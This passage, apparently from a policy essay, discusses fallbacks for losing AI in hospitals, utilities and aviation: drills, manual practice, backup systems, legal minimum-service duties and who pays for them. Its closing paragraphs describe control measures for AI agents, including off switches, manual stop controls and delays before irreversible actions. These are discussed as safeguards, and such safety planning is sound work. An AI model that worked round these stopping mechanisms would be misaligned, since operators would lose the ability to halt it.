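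An off switch makes such a test easier to run. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that, before launching an AI tool, some American health systems now design a way to turn it off. A hospital could turn the tool off on one ward for one shift, record what went wrong, fix it, and then try a longer period without warning the staff.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, announced its *Fragile Foundations Sprint* in August 2026 and began it on 3 September. The 100-day volunteer project aims to help small and rural providers of services such as water, power and medical care, which lack the resources to defend themselves against attackers who use AI. Its five working groups cover the consequences of failures, the role of equipment suppliers, practical guidance, unconventional defences, and policy and incentives.

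The guidance group thinks these operators need engineering help and simpler systems more than additional security software. It suggests disconnecting equipment that an operator can't protect and holding a "Day Without Internet" drill, in which staff run the service manually. These proposals are early and haven't been tested. The institute plans to present the project's findings on 9 December, according to *100 Days Later* (2026).

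Drills take up staff time and may briefly make the service worse. They can also give false confidence. After ten successes in a row, the chance of failure the next time could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A one-day drill also reveals little about the second month of a real crisis, when the paper forms have run out and the staff are exhausted.

### What airlines have learned about practice

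Drills show whether people still have a skill, but keeping it takes regular practice. Airlines have decades of experience with this problem because automation flies most of each flight, but pilots must take over when it fails. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines averaged less than five minutes of hand flying per flight. At five minutes per flight, a pilot who takes the controls on half of their flights would get about 17 hours of practice a year from 400 short-haul flights, or about two hours from 50 long-haul flights.

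The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises that pilots must be able to fly by hand at any time, even for a whole flight. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly some entire departures and arrivals manually, on normal flights as well as in simulators. The captain should decide when this is safe, based on factors such as weather, traffic and fatigue. Airlines should also set unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without automatic thrust or guidance, because pilots know the standard ones so well that passing them may not show much skill.

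The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) warned against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The warning is sensible, but it also shows that even aviation has no established minimum amount of practice. The only numbers for AI come from models such as the one in *The enrichment paradox*, where people who did a fifth of the work without AI were left with less than a third of full ability.

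Practising on real flights also carries some risk. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, encourages manual flying in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) but advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise it with passengers on board. Both regulators' advice is voluntary, and European airlines' policies range from using full automation for everything except take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain height.

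Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes why pilots may not practise flying by hand even when regulators encourage it. In a survey of about 23 airlines, 30% said they knew little about their pilots' manual skills. Respondents said that pilots avoid manual flying because they fear that monitoring software will flag small deviations, and that many airlines discourage or ban manual flying on normal flights. Less experienced pilots also practise less than experienced ones. The survey was small and relied on what airlines chose to report, but doctors or grid operators whose employers track every error would have the same reason to avoid practising without automation.

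*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment. If those safeguards include sessions without AI, hospitals will have to accept slightly worse results in those sessions, or staff will find reasons to skip them. Hospitals will also have to decide how much extra risk patients should bear today so that doctors can cope without AI later.

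### Other suppliers and local systems

A second AI supplier helps when the first has an outage, has a dangerous flaw or is banned by law. The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies sold similar models. But keeping two suppliers means paying for and testing both, and they may still share a cloud provider or make the same mistakes. A simpler program that follows fixed rules may be a better backup than another large model because it is less likely to fail for the same reason as the first, though it will do the job less well in normal conditions.

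A water plant could keep a small AI model on its own computer, with backup power, to use when the internet or a distant data centre fails. If that model also failed, the pumps could stay at their last safe setting until an operator took over. The plant would need spare hardware and someone able to maintain it, and the local model would probably be less capable than the online one.

Utility Dive describes guidance from the United States and six allied countries on using AI in industrial equipment. The guidance advises operators to consider whether they need AI at all and to plan fail-safes, which are ways for equipment to fail without causing harm. This advice is easy to follow before installing a system. An operator who plans fail-safes only afterwards may find that they depend on the program that has failed.

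### A minimum service that the law requires

These measures depend on organisations choosing to adopt them. Perez would make hospitals, banks and utilities legally responsible for continuing essential services when AI is interrupted. They would have to restore only a defined minimum of service, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. Each sector would have its own rules because interruptions do more harm in some than in others. The supervising authority would also need a plan for continuing to act if it ordered the shutdown of AI that it used itself.

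Perez borrows the approach from climate law, which includes preparing for the harm that prevention fails to stop. No country has tried imposing this duty for AI. The EU's AI Act mentions backup plans only as one possible way to make a system robust.

Guaranteeing a minimum can cost much less than a full backup. A city that normally supplies 150 litres of water per person each day might have to guarantee only 20, which a small crew with a few manually operated pumps could perhaps deliver. The rule would also have to specify how long the supply must last, because a company could meet a one-day requirement from its storage tanks without anyone knowing how to run the pumps. Fines would be little use after a global catastrophe, so inspectors would have to watch companies deliver the minimum beforehand.

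Perez also proposes that institutions keep copies of essential records offline, where no AI agent can reach them, and test whether they can restore them. Individuals would have a right to usable copies of their own medical and financial records. A patient's copy would help a doctor treat them after a cyberattack destroyed the hospital's database, provided the doctor had a way to read the copy.

### What a fallback is worth

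Suppose a fallback costs a sector 1% of its output each year. Suppose also that there is a 0.5% chance each year of losing AI, and that without the fallback this loss would do harm worth three years of the sector's output, including harm to everyone who relies on the sector. If the fallback would prevent all of this harm, its expected saving each year is 0.005 × 3, or 1.5% of a year's output, which is more than it costs.

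The result is easy to reverse. If the chance of losing AI is 0.2% a year, the expected saving falls to 0.6% and the fallback isn't worth its cost. All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

| Case | Yearly chance of losing AI | Chance that the fallback works | Yearly cost | Expected yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.5% | 100% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Losing AI is less likely | 0.2% | 100% | 1% | 0.6% |
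| Nobody tests the fallback | 0.5% | 50% | 1% | 0.75% |
| Regular tests | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2% | 1.35% |

In the last two rows, an untested fallback loses money on average, but spending another 0.2% on tests makes it worthwhile. Cutting the tests to save money could therefore waste the rest of the budget.

A fallback that always works is worth its cost if the chance of losing AI is above about 0.33% a year, or once in 300 years. Nobody knows whether the true chance is that high. Even Denkenberger and colleagues' estimates for the loss of industry are mostly judgments, and they concern a different event. This kind of calculation therefore can't show whether an expensive fallback is worthwhile, but it is more useful for finding cheap ones that are. At a tenth of the cost, the same fallback would be worth having even if AI failed only once in 3,000 years.

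### Who would pay for it

The main objection to these measures is that competition leads companies to cut spare capacity. A company that maintains a fallback pays for all of it, while others get much of the benefit, as with keeping operators in practice. If the companies in the starting example would bear only one of the three years' worth of harm, the fallback would save them an expected 0.5% a year and cost them 1%. A company that paid anyway would have higher costs than its rivals and might lose customers to them long before any catastrophe.

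There is some evidence of this pressure. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* lists competition among the reasons AI is entering essential sectors faster than the usual cycle of planning and testing allows. In aviation, AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* describes a push by Airbus and Dassault to let one pilot fly alone during cruise. Airlines could then send two pilots on some long flights that now need three or four.

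Regulation can reduce the pressure to cut spare human capacity by making every company pay to keep it. According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, EASA doesn't expect single-pilot operations to be possible within the next decade. EASA was concerned with ordinary flight safety rather than global catastrophes, but its decision shows that a regulator can preserve capacity that manufacturers would like to reduce. Regulation works less well where companies compete with rivals in countries without the rule, and it can bankrupt a small rural utility that has few customers to share the cost.

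Insurers could reward preparation by charging a utility less if it passed a yearly test of operating without AI, and the *Fragile Foundations Sprint* plans to suggest questions that operators can ask their insurers. This should work for ordinary outages. If 1,000 companies each have a 0.5% chance of a claim in a given year and their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about five claims a year. But if one event would hit them all, the insurer will receive no claims in most years and then 1,000 at once, which few insurers could pay. A payout also wouldn't restore the water supply if nobody could run the pumps.

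Public provision avoids that problem because the government pays for the fallback, for instance by employing reserve operators or giving small utilities manual equipment. One reserve crew could cheaply serve ten utilities if the utilities failed at different times, but after a large solar storm all ten might need it on the same day. Governments may also cut the budget after many years without an emergency.

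Some proposals for public support would mainly protect the AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) says this would unlock federal resources for security, although agencies might struggle over who should lead. Better security makes the AI more likely to keep working, but it doesn't help people manage without it. It may even make them less able to if companies decide they no longer need a fallback.

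Many people who work on technology also want institutions to take the lead. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports the views of 386 experts, out of more than 4,000 invited. Of those who responded, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives and key social systems within ten years, and 45% thought people would be at most "a little" resilient to that change. The sample wasn't random and the response rate was below 10%, so these figures can't be generalized to all experts.

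Respondents in the center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026) proposed that employers ban AI in some areas of work, which could keep some skills in use. But the canvass was about living with AI, so it doesn't help much in identifying which skills people would need if a catastrophe took AI away.

### When the measures conflict

Using different AI systems adds complexity, which can cancel out the gain in reliability. Suppose a plant's AI system is unavailable 1% of the time. If the plant adds an equally reliable system from another supplier, and the two share a tenth of their failures, both would be unavailable only about 0.11% of the time. But the plant also needs a switch between them. If that switch fails 1% of the time and stops both systems, the plant is without AI about 1.1% of the time, slightly more than before it paid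 for the second system. Staff also have to learn how both systems behave, which leaves less time to practise working without either.

Disconnecting equipment conflicts with defending it. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to the US government, some of which would help operators use AI to defend industrial equipment. The *Fragile Foundations Sprint* says the small operators it aims to help are unlikely to use such defences. Both could be right, since a village waterworks, unlike a large power company, can't employ people to supervise a defensive AI system. Even a disconnected plant needs software updates, which somebody has to carry in without introducing malicious software.

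Local AI can also make a dangerous system harder to stop, because neither the developer nor a government can remotely switch off a plant's AI if it can run without the internet. Perez would require equipment controlled by an AI agent to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use to stop it safely, without a password or technical knowledge. A plant could then keep its AI running through a network failure, and the operator beside the pump could still turn it off. The control would have to be hard to press by accident.

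Perez suggests a waiting period for some irreversible actions so that a person could intervene, such as holding a payment before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. This would protect a bank's records from a faulty AI agent with little downside. If an AI system is balancing a power grid, waiting even a minute could cause a blackout, but Perez would exempt cases where delay is dangerous.
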